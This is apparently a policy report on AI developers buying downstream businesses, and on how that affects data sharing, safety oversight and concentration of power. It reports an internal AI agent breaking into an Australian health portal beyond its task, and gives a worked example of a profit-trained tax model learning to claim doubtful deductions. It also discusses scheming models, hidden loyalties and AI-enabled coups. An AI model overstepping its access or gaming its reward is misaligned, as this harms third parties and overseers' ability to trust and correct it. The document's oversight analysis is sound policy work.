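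Setting a price is no easier. Google tried several methods of valuing its search data, and the totals ranged from millions of dollars to more than $20 billion. The Commission rejected them all and based the price on cost, which an auditor can at least check. It still needed six months of formal proceedings and more than 300 pages to specify how one company should share its search data. Judges hearing a private antitrust case would have less technical help, so the doubts raised in *Trinko* about courts setting terms seem well founded. Those doubts support giving the job to a regulator more than they support never ordering access.

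Sharing deployment data would also need more supervision than sharing search logs. An order that listed the fields in Tax AI's first version would have missed the useful ones that engineers added later, as a data contract would have. Covering every future field might discourage the owner from adding any. A one-time copy, like the US order's copy of Google's index, avoids this problem, but it would suit records that age slowly, such as unpublished drug results, much better than coding logs.

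## Effects on safety oversight

A developer that owns the business where its AI model works gets a fuller view of the model's failures, but regulators, customers and the public may learn less about them. Anyone can study a search engine by using it, while outsiders see much less of a model that works inside such a business.

### Use inside the developer's own group

Many AI safety rules take effect when a developer releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety group Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, the practice of making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It focuses on two dangers. A company might unknowingly build its next models with the help of a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A small group might also gain great power without outsiders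 noticing.

Other dangerous industries face controls long before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before possessing the Ebola virus, and a company needs a permit to test a new pesticide. AI developers generally need no permit to use their own models.

Stix and colleagues limit their argument to the most advanced general systems, which would exclude a model built only to fill in tax forms. But a developer could give its accounting firm the same general model that its researchers use, perhaps before the public can try it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

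California law leaves unclear whether giving a model to a subsidiary counts as internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a "third party", but does not specify whether a subsidiary is one. It defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, but uses the term only to decide whether a developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, the level above which stricter duties apply. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Deployment Company, which it controls, is not a third party. That argument would be much weaker for Thrive Holdings, in which OpenAI has a minority stake.

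SB 53 also has an exception for sharing a model with a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A developer that bought an accounting firm mainly to obtain training data might claim this exception, although the firm's clients would be relying on the results.

The EU's AI Act covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". The Act's duties for general-purpose models start only when a model goes on the market. The Act's explanatory Recital 97 counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect people's rights. An accounting firm serves clients, so its use of a model would probably not qualify. The recital also says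 the rules should always apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

Pistillo still considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Even if it does, it would not cover most work that an American accounting firm does for American clients.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own use | Probably covered once the model is part of a working system | Covered, mainly through confidential risk summaries |
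| Use by a subsidiary that serves clients | Probably covered if the firm is in the EU | Unclear whether the subsidiary is a "third party" |
| Information about internal use | A general description of safety procedures, and serious incidents | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and critical incidents |
| Who judges whether a change is large enough to report | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer |

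*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California gets summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check those summaries. Developers must also review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word.

Internal systems can also change faster than developers report on them. Crete's tax system improved greatly in its first six weeks, less than half of California's usual reporting period. The engineers mostly changed the software around the model, so they probably would not have had to report a new model. A change that made the system worse could go unreported in the same way.

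### What an independent customer can do

An accounting firm that buys AI from an outside supplier can switch to another model, sue, complain publicly or report the supplier to an authority. If the supplier owns the firm, the firm's managers can complain to it, but suing would mostly move money within the group, and they could lose their jobs for complaining publicly. They may also need the owner's permission to use a competitor's model. Thrive Holdings has kept the freedom to use other companies' models, so its firms could still leave OpenAI if OpenAI's models proved unreliable.

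An independent firm may hide failures too, because it does not want clients to know that its returns contain mistakes. But it has a reason to seek compensation from the supplier, and if it sues, the lawsuit creates records that outsiders can sometimes read.

Employees could report problems that their managers keep quiet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a California portal that accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. However, SB 53's own protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An accountant at a subsidiary would rarely qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might help. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection late in the process, according to a California Assembly analysis.

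### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already failed to get private data from another health agency. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

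| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The Australian prime minister said disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

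A reporting deadline would have shortened only the part of this delay that came after OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's, would have required a report by 27 August. New York's 72-hour limit for critical safety incidents would have required one by 15 August.

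California's SB 53 deadline would almost certainly not have applied even if the breach had happened there. The law mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that makes a catastrophe materially more likely by deceiving its developer to escape control. A break-in that exposes non-public statistics fits none of these categories.

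Once the agency knew, it had strong reasons to investigate and complain. If the agent had instead broken into the files of an accounting firm that OpenAI owned, OpenAI could have fixed the flaw without disclosing it outside the group, unless another law required it to tell the clients or a regulator.

### Losses that fall on the owner

Ownership can also make a developer more careful, because contracts usually limit what a supplier pays for mistakes. Suppose an extra check on an AI tax system costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $5 million loss from 10% to 2%. The check saves $400,000 a year on average, so an owner that bears the full loss has good reason to pay for it. A supplier that owes at most $500,000 would save only $40,000. Its customer could offer to pay for the check, but would first need to know how often the system fails and whether the check works.

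An owner can also investigate failures more thoroughly, since it keeps access to the staff involved and to results that arrive late, such as tax audits. But its incentive to be careful works only when it bears the loss. The Medicare breach mainly affected an outside agency, and a developer can limit its losses by keeping a risky business in a separate company. The owner may also fully understand a failure without reporting it to anyone.

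### Whether sector regulators can examine a model

An AI developer that buys a regulated business also becomes subject to that business's regulators. Many of these regulators can demand records, but far fewer can readily test a large AI model.

| Business in the United States | What regulators can examine | Does this include the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparation | Returns and the preparer's records | Rarely |
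| Drug development | Trial records, laboratories and factories | Sometimes, if a model's output supports an application |
| Medical software | Software that counts as a medical device | Yes, but some software that advises doctors is exempt |
| Banking | The bank and services that suppliers perform for it | Yes, in principle |

Tax law restricts this kind of inspection. Section 7612 of the US tax code limits the IRS's power to demand the source code of tax software. The IRS must usually show first that it cannot reasonably check a tax item any other way. Congress wrote the rule for ordinary programs, and it is unclear how it would apply to the billions of numbers inside an AI model. The IRS can penalise the accounting firm for a bad return, which gives the owner a reason to fix the system but does not identify the fault.

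The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to submit detailed trial plans and results, which it can compare with the original records. It judges whether a drug is safe and effective, regardless of how the company discovered it. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a way to assess AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness, but excluded models used only to discover drugs. A developer's chemistry model could therefore suggest dangerous compounds for years without the FDA testing the model.

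Bank regulators have the clearest power to oversee AI suppliers. They can examine a service that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed it itself, even if the supplier owns no bank. US law also largely keeps commercial companies from owning ordinary banks. Vertical integration therefore adds little oversight in banking.

An inspector could sometimes test a model without its code. A tax authority, for example, could run 1,000 invented returns with known answers through the system and count the errors. It would need staff who can design such tests and permission to repeat them when the system changes. It would also need the system's logs, because a model may behave differently in real work than in tests. By contrast, Kwon and Casper note that US inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data.

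Sector rules can help even without access to the model. Tax preparers must tell the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days if they discover that someone has obtained the unencrypted data of at least 500 customers without authorisation. Hospitals have similar duties for patient records. These rules would cover many breaches that SB 53 leaves out, but not bad advice from a model. Licensed accountants and doctors also have professional duties, and the risk of losing a licence gives them a reason to refuse an unsafe system, whoever owns their employer.

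### Profit as a training reward

An AI developer that owns a firm sees each client's fees, the cost of the work and whether the client comes back. It could use this data to score a model in reinforcement learning. A developer that only supplies the firm seldom has all of this data and does not earn the firm's profit.

Suppose a doubtful deduction raises a client's refund, which makes the client 10 percentage points more likely to come back next year. If the firm earns $50 in profit per tax return, the deduction is worth $5 to it. If the IRS audits 4 in 1,000 returns and fines the firm $1,000 each time it finds such a deduction, the expected fine is $4, so a model trained to maximise profit would learn to claim the deduction.

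In reality, an odd deduction may attract more audits, and a client might sue. But the example shows that profit is a poor measure of good work when mistakes are hard to detect, because it rewards the model for mistakes that no one catches.

An owner could score the model against the judgment of experienced accountants whose bonuses do not depend on the size of the refund or on whether the client comes back. The owner could still use profit to decide prices and staffing. Outsiders would struggle to check that profit did not affect the training scores, because those scores are kept inside the company.

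### Safety logs with commercial value

The records that reveal misuse of a model can also be useful for training. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring all customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The requirement also covered businesses that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one succeeds.

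By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see those that Anthropic's automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. In its launch text, quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic also ruled out using the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety.

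One commenter objected that the promise to delete data in "almost all cases" gave Anthropic too much discretion to keep it. Dinneen and Vagle saw the new requirement as a sign that a developer with an exceptional model can change its customers' data terms. Customers have to rely on Anthropic's controls and on employees who might report a breach, as they do with other promises about training.

The customers had considerable bargaining power. About three months later, Anthropic announced a system it had designed with more than 100 of them, including large banks. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for misuse, but they send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced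 a similar policy a month earlier, The Stack reported, so competition may also have helped. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some eligible customers can use the company's Fable models without any retention while it phases in the system, though its real-time filters still apply.

Under the new system, a warning about misuse may go to the customer's own managers when they are the ones misusing the model. But the system also leaves the logs with a separate organisation, which makes it harder for the developer to delete evidence or train on the data unnoticed.

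A developer that owns the customer controls both sides of this arrangement, so no contract has to limit how it uses the logs. It could decide internally to move them from the safety team to the training team, as far as clients' rights and privacy law allow. It could also keep far more data than safety requires and call all of it necessary monitoring. A fixed deletion date and an outside check of who copied the logs would make both practices harder.

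### When sharing data spreads danger

Orders like those Google faces, which require a developer to share data with rivals, would let more people examine the records but would also create more places from which someone could steal them. If each company holding the data has an independent 2% chance of a breach each year, the annual chance of at least one breach rises from 2% with one company to about 20% with eleven.

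The harm from a breach depends on what is in the records. A patient cannot replace a stolen medical history the way a programmer can replace a stolen password. Coding logs may describe security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so recipients should not get these logs until the software's owner has had time to repair it.

Some data could also give the recipient's models dangerous abilities. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, reported that they had changed a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. Still, a drug company's unpublished records show which compounds proved poisonous. Rivals have the strongest case for access to such records, which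 may also be the most dangerous to share.

AI logs can carry similar risks. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. A rival that received detailed logs of Mythos finding security flaws could train its own model on them without adding similar safeguards.

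A court could make recipients work with the data in a secure facility instead of giving them copies. This would protect patients' names fairly well, but it would not stop recipients from leaving with a model that had learned a dangerous skill. If the data could teach such a skill, the court would have to restrict what recipients could train, have the resulting models tested before release, or refuse access. Corrections to ordinary tax returns are unlikely to teach a model anything dangerous, so privacy is the main concern there.

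### Conditions for outside oversight

Regulators could close the gap for subsidiaries by treating a model as released when a subsidiary uses it to serve the public. Kwon and Casper suggest a broader version, in which duties depend on what a system does rather than whether the company calls its work research or deployment. A developer could still test a model on old tax returns without publishing a report, but would have to publish one before the model prepared returns for paying clients.

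Subsidiaries should also report serious incidents directly to an authority, without needing the parent company's approval. The definition of a serious incident would have to include break-ins like the one in Australia and errors that affect many clients, but it could not include every mistake. The hypothetical accounting firm makes tens of thousands of corrections in a season, and a regulator would learn little from receiving them all. Legal protection for staff and contractors who report incidents would help when managers failed to do so.

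Outside auditors would need to see the model, its logs and its training scores. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them. If auditors checked 200 of the firm's returns at random and 2% of all its returns had a serious error, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only one return in 1,000 had such an error, their chance would fall to 18%. Audits are therefore good at finding common faults, but incident reports are more likely to reveal rare ones.

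Developers also need a reason to comply. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which its stricter duties begin. Kwon and Casper mention fines that rise with a company's revenue, and a ban on releasing models to customers until the developer's internal use complies with the rules. The ban would be a strong incentive for a developer that earns most of its money from selling access to models, but a weaker one for a developer that had come to earn most of its money from the businesses it owned.

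## Effects on the concentration of power

A developer that earned most of its money from its own businesses could become very powerful without dominating any single market. No developer is close to that position. The leading ones don't have enough cash to buy large parts of many industries, though they could buy more by using partners' money or paying in shares. Most arguments that AI will concentrate power would hold even if developers never bought another business.

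### A tenth of everything

"Concentration" can mean three things. A company may have a large share of one market, which lets it raise prices there. It may own businesses in many markets without leading any of them. Or its leaders may have power over government, for example because officials rely on the company's systems. A company can have one kind of power without another, as when the only maker of a rare machine part has a monopoly but probably little political influence.

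Merger law mainly examines one market at a time. Suppose an AI developer enters twenty sectors, each with sales of $100 billion a year, and in each it buys ten firms with 1% of the market. US authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the market shares. They presume harm only if a merger raises this index by more than 100 points and also leaves either a highly concentrated market or a company with more than 30%. In each sector:

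Before: 10 × 1² = 10 points

After: 10² = 100 points

The ten purchases together add 90 points, which is below the threshold. The group has 10% of each of the twenty sectors, so within one sector it is no larger than a competitor that has 10% of that sector alone. Across all twenty, its sales are $200 billion, twenty times that competitor's. If each sector employs 500,000 people and the group employs 10% of them, it has a million employees.

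An AI developer that owned a tenth of each of twenty sectors could cover losses in one sector with profits from another, and train one model on records from all twenty. If five developers did this, together they would own half of every sector, yet each market would still look competitive. They might compete less fiercely than companies that each operated in only one sector, because a price war in one sector could spread to the other nineteen. In *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, Evans and Kessides (1994) found such an effect among US airlines, which charged higher fares on routes where the airlines also competed with each other on many other routes.

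### Market tipping

Korinek and Vipra see several forces that could tip the market for general AI models to a single developer. The cost of training a leading model is rising fast, which reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support. If training costs $10 billion a year and customers pay $50 billion more than it costs to serve them, five developers can survive. If training then costs $30 billion and the margin grows to $60 billion, only two can. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

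Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models builds the next model sooner. Neither this loop nor the cost of training depends on owning accounting firms. Ownership matters mainly for the data feedback loop, which Korinek and Vipra do not consider the main source of better models. Owned firms would also be loyal customers, but their fees for the model would only move money within the group unless the firms' own clients covered those fees.

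In Korinek and Vipra's most extreme scenario, AI can do any cognitive work, and whoever controls the dominant model gains unprecedented power. That developer could collect most of an accounting firm's profit by raising the price of its model, so it would not need to own the firm. Owning industries is more useful to a developer when several models are equally good and no developer can charge a high price for its own.

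Favoured access to AI models could link the AI market to the industries a developer enters. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. A developer that owned a bank or law firm would have a reason to give it early access to every model.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, directly concerns power over government. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could remove this check. The three dangers the report describes all require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

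| Danger | What has to happen | Role of owning industries |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI replaces soldiers and officials, and obeys the person at the top | None for a president; some for a developer that owns military contractors |
| Secret loyalty | Someone builds a hidden loyalty into a model that armies or governments later use | Small, because selling the model would spread it too |
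| Exclusive access | A few people control much better AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons | Indirect, if a developer keeps its best model for its own businesses |

The type of industry an AI developer buys into matters more than the number of industries, because owning accounting firms or rental agencies does not bring it closer to controlling an army. Buying a company that maintains a government's computers or builds its drones would be much more worrying. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, but this would protect them less if the same developer owned two suppliers that seemed independent.

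The strongest link between vertical integration and coups is a developer's exclusive access to its best model. If a developer earned more by using that model inside its own firms than by selling access, it could keep the model from everyone else, and outsiders would know less about what the model could do.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power gradually, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently. These systems serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

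The central step, replacing human work, does not depend on who owns the firms. Ten thousand independent accounting firms could each cut staff because their competitors did, and accountants would lose as much influence as if one company had bought all the firms.

Ownership affects who gains from automation and how fast it happens. Suppose a firm with $5 million in fees pays $3 million in wages, and AI halves its wage bill at little cost. If many firms competed, most of the $1.5 million saved would eventually go to clients through lower fees. If one group owned most of the firms in the trade, it could keep much of the money and spend some of it on lobbying. It could also automate all its firms in the same month, whereas independent owners would decide at different times, giving governments longer to react.

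*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. These scenarios also assume that voters would fail to use the power they still had, for example by taxing the owners of AI. Oil states are a partial precedent. Many governments that live on oil revenue are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

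### Competition and open models

One reply to all these fears is that several developers compete. OpenAI once clearly led the market, but in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue fell behind Anthropic's for the first time (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Price cuts and discounts then took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic would not have needed to give up that revenue if it could ignore its rivals.

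Competition between AI developers is, for now, a good answer to the fear that the market will tip to one of them. It is a weaker answer to concerns about ownership across many sectors, since five competing developers could each own a tenth of the economy. Forethought thinks a coup is much more likely if one project is far ahead, but still sees a serious risk if several companies have similar capabilities, because the leaders of any one of them could misuse its AI systems.

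Another reply is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow the leading models within months. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on such a model and came close to the best coding agents. An independent accounting firm could therefore refuse a developer's terms and still have a good model. But downloading a model does not give anyone the developer's businesses, clients or private records.

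The spread of strong models can also be dangerous. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reach rivals and open models, a smaller group could cause serious political disruption. Although open models make it harder for a few executives to have exclusive access, they also make it easier for a few outsiders to attack.

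### What the developers can afford

The most practical objection is that industries cost too much to buy. The twenty-sector group would need firms with combined annual sales of $200 billion. If each firm's price equals one year of its sales, as it did for the hypothetical accounting firm, the group would cost $200 billion.

Anthropic has more money available than anyone making such an estimate would have assumed a year or two ago. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its stock market debut and that seven chip and cloud companies had bought another $26.0 billion of its shares. Together these come to about $264 billion, before subtracting fees and anything it has spent since September.

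Most of this money already has a use. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mainly on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Paying the $69.8 billion from its reserves would leave Anthropic with about $194 billion, slightly less than the price of the group. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to only $68 billion a year, so its sales must grow quickly just to pay for computing.

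Profits would not help much either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. At that rate, it would need 20 years to earn $200 billion.

OpenAI's finances are much tighter. According to Dina, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. The gap in revenue is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. At the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses.

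The objection therefore holds for twenty sectors but not for one. A tenth of a $100 billion sector would cost $10 billion, less than 4% of Anthropic's available money. Developers can also pay in shares, as SpaceX did for Cursor. Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If it issued $200 billion of new shares at that valuation, its existing shareholders would still own about 88% of the company. They would have to agree that accounting firms were worth the dilution, and the sellers would have to accept shares whose price could fall sharply.

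### Partners' money

A developer can control a business without paying for all of it. Suppose it owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of every firm in the twenty-sector group. The developer's part of the $200 billion is:

0.51 × 0.51 × $200 billion ≈ $52 billion

If lenders supply half the purchase price, its contribution falls to $26 billion. This structure is called a pyramid, and business families in many countries have used pyramids to control far more assets than they own.

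In a pyramid, the developer would receive only about 26% of the firms' profits but 100% of what they paid for its model. It would therefore have a reason to overcharge them at the other investors' expense, a practice economists call tunnelling. Investors who expect tunnelling will demand vetoes or a lower price for their shares.

Real ventures give developers less control than they have in this example. OpenAI controls the Deployment Company but not its clients, and it holds only a minority stake in Thrive Holdings, for which it paid no cash. Partners' money therefore removes most of the financial limit on a developer that wants revenue or some access to records. But a developer that wants to decide how thousands of firms behave still has to buy control or persuade investors to give it up.

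Outside investment can also weaken competition between developers. Google and Microsoft, which have competing models, were among the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares in November. According to Korinek and Vipra, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024. An investor in two rivals gains less from a price war between them, though a small stake may give it little influence over either.

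### Railways, banks and the zaibatsu

Governments have separated industries before. In the early 1900s, several US railways also owned coal mines in Pennsylvania. When a railway charged a high freight rate, its own mine's payments stayed in the group, but the rate could ruin an independent mine that depended on the same line. In 1906 Congress passed the commodities clause, which barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced or owned, with an exemption for timber.

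Railways could easily avoid the clause. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could carry coal from a mining company in which it owned shares. Later rulings applied the clause to railways that ran the mining company as a mere department, but the Court did not order the break-up of Reading, a holding company that controlled both railways and mines, until 1920. A similar law for AI would need to cover subsidiaries and holding companies from the start.

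One of the main targets of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 was Transamerica, which controlled banks in several western states as well as insurance and industrial companies. The Act generally treated 25% of the voting shares as control, and it made companies that controlled two or more banks sell most of their other businesses. Transamerica gave up its banks instead. But the Act exempted companies that owned only one bank, and many large banks reorganised to use the exemption until Congress closed it in 1970.

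The separation of banking from ordinary commerce has largely survived since then, which shows that such a rule can last. Its benefits are harder to measure. Germany long let banks own large stakes in industry and still built a successful economy.

The Japanese zaibatsu were closer to the twenty-sector group. They were family-controlled groups with banks, mines, shipping lines and factories under a central holding company. Hadley reports in *Antitrust in Japan* (1970) that the four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about 10% of the capital of Japanese companies in 1937 and about 25% by the end of the Second World War.

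The zaibatsu's wealth did not give them control of the Japanese state. They financed political parties, but the parties lost power to the army during the 1930s, and in 1932 a nationalist assassinated Mitsui's chief, Dan Takuma. The zaibatsu still profited from military orders, and historians disagree about how far these groups supported the war.

After the war, the American occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies, sold their shares to the public and removed the families from control. They planned to consider 325 large companies for break-up but split only 11, because the United States had come to care more about Japan's economic recovery. They also left the big banks intact. In the 1950s many of the old companies formed new groups around those banks by buying each other's shares, though the families never regained control.

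### Khan's case for separation

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that a dominant online platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it, citing the railway and bank laws as precedents. Such a platform can favour its own products and exploit what it learns about its rivals. Authorities can forbid this behaviour, but they then have to detect it. Separation removes the motive and limits how far a company can extend its power from one market into others.

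The argument for separation applies well to AI because misuse of data is hard to detect. A developer that owns no accounting firm gains nothing by giving accounting firms a worse model, and an authority can check who owns a firm much more easily than what data went into a model. Separation would also counter a side effect of privacy law, which Korinek and Vipra note can encourage companies to merge by restricting the transfer of data between them.

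The main objection to separation is that it loses the efficiencies of integration. Several US states have barred oil refiners from running their own petrol stations. Vita (2000), in *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control*, estimated that these laws raised the price of petrol by about 2.6 cents a gallon. In the AI example from merger law, an accounting firm owned by the developer could save up to 2.5% of its revenue by getting the model at cost. For the twenty-sector group, that would be $5 billion a year. Separation would also stop the developer from reorganising work and following results for years, which may matter more than the price of the model.

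Contracts can recover some of these benefits. A developer could sell the model cheaply in return for a share of the savings, or pay a firm to keep better records. The loss from separation is the difference between the benefits of ownership and those of the best available contract, and nobody has measured it for AI. Separation is easier to justify for a dominant developer than for one of several equals, because a dominant developer could do more harm.

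### Where a line could run

A law would have to define an AI developer and the businesses a developer may not own. A wide rule might let developers sell only access to their models. A narrower rule could let them sell applications but bar them from controlling a business that does other work for its own clients. The table assumes the narrow rule defines control as the bank law does, by 25% of the votes or a controlling influence.

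| Arrangement | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Code | Barred | Allowed |
| SpaceX's ownership of Cursor | Barred | Allowed |
| SpaceX's combination of rockets and Grok | Barred | Barred |
| OpenAI's control of the Deployment Company | Barred | Unclear, because it installs AI for its clients |
| OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings | Barred | Allowed, if it is below 25% and brings no control |

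The wide rule would be absurd because it would ban the products through which most people use AI. The narrow rule would leave Cursor's data with SpaceX and might not apply to Thrive Holdings, the arrangement closest to owning a service industry. Legislators could tighten the narrow rule by adopting another part of the bank law, which generally lets a bank's parent hold no more than 5% of the votes in an unrelated company. But a developer could still obtain the data by contract, as SpaceX did before it bought Cursor.

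A government could instead begin with the sectors that most directly affect its own power, such as defence, government computing and the news media. Forethought's argument supports this order. Accounting could come later, because a developer with less than 1% of that industry poses little danger there.

None of these rules would apply to a developer that stayed out of the listed sectors and bought a tenth of the rest of the economy. A 2013 Israeli law tries to address that kind of concentration. It limits pyramids of publicly traded companies to two layers, separates large financial companies from large non-financial ones, and requires officials to consider concentration across the whole economy before awarding important licences. A similar AI law could require the authorities to add up a developer's purchases in all sectors and block further ones above a set total. The limit would be somewhat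 arbitrary, but the law could still let the developer's existing businesses grow by winning customers.
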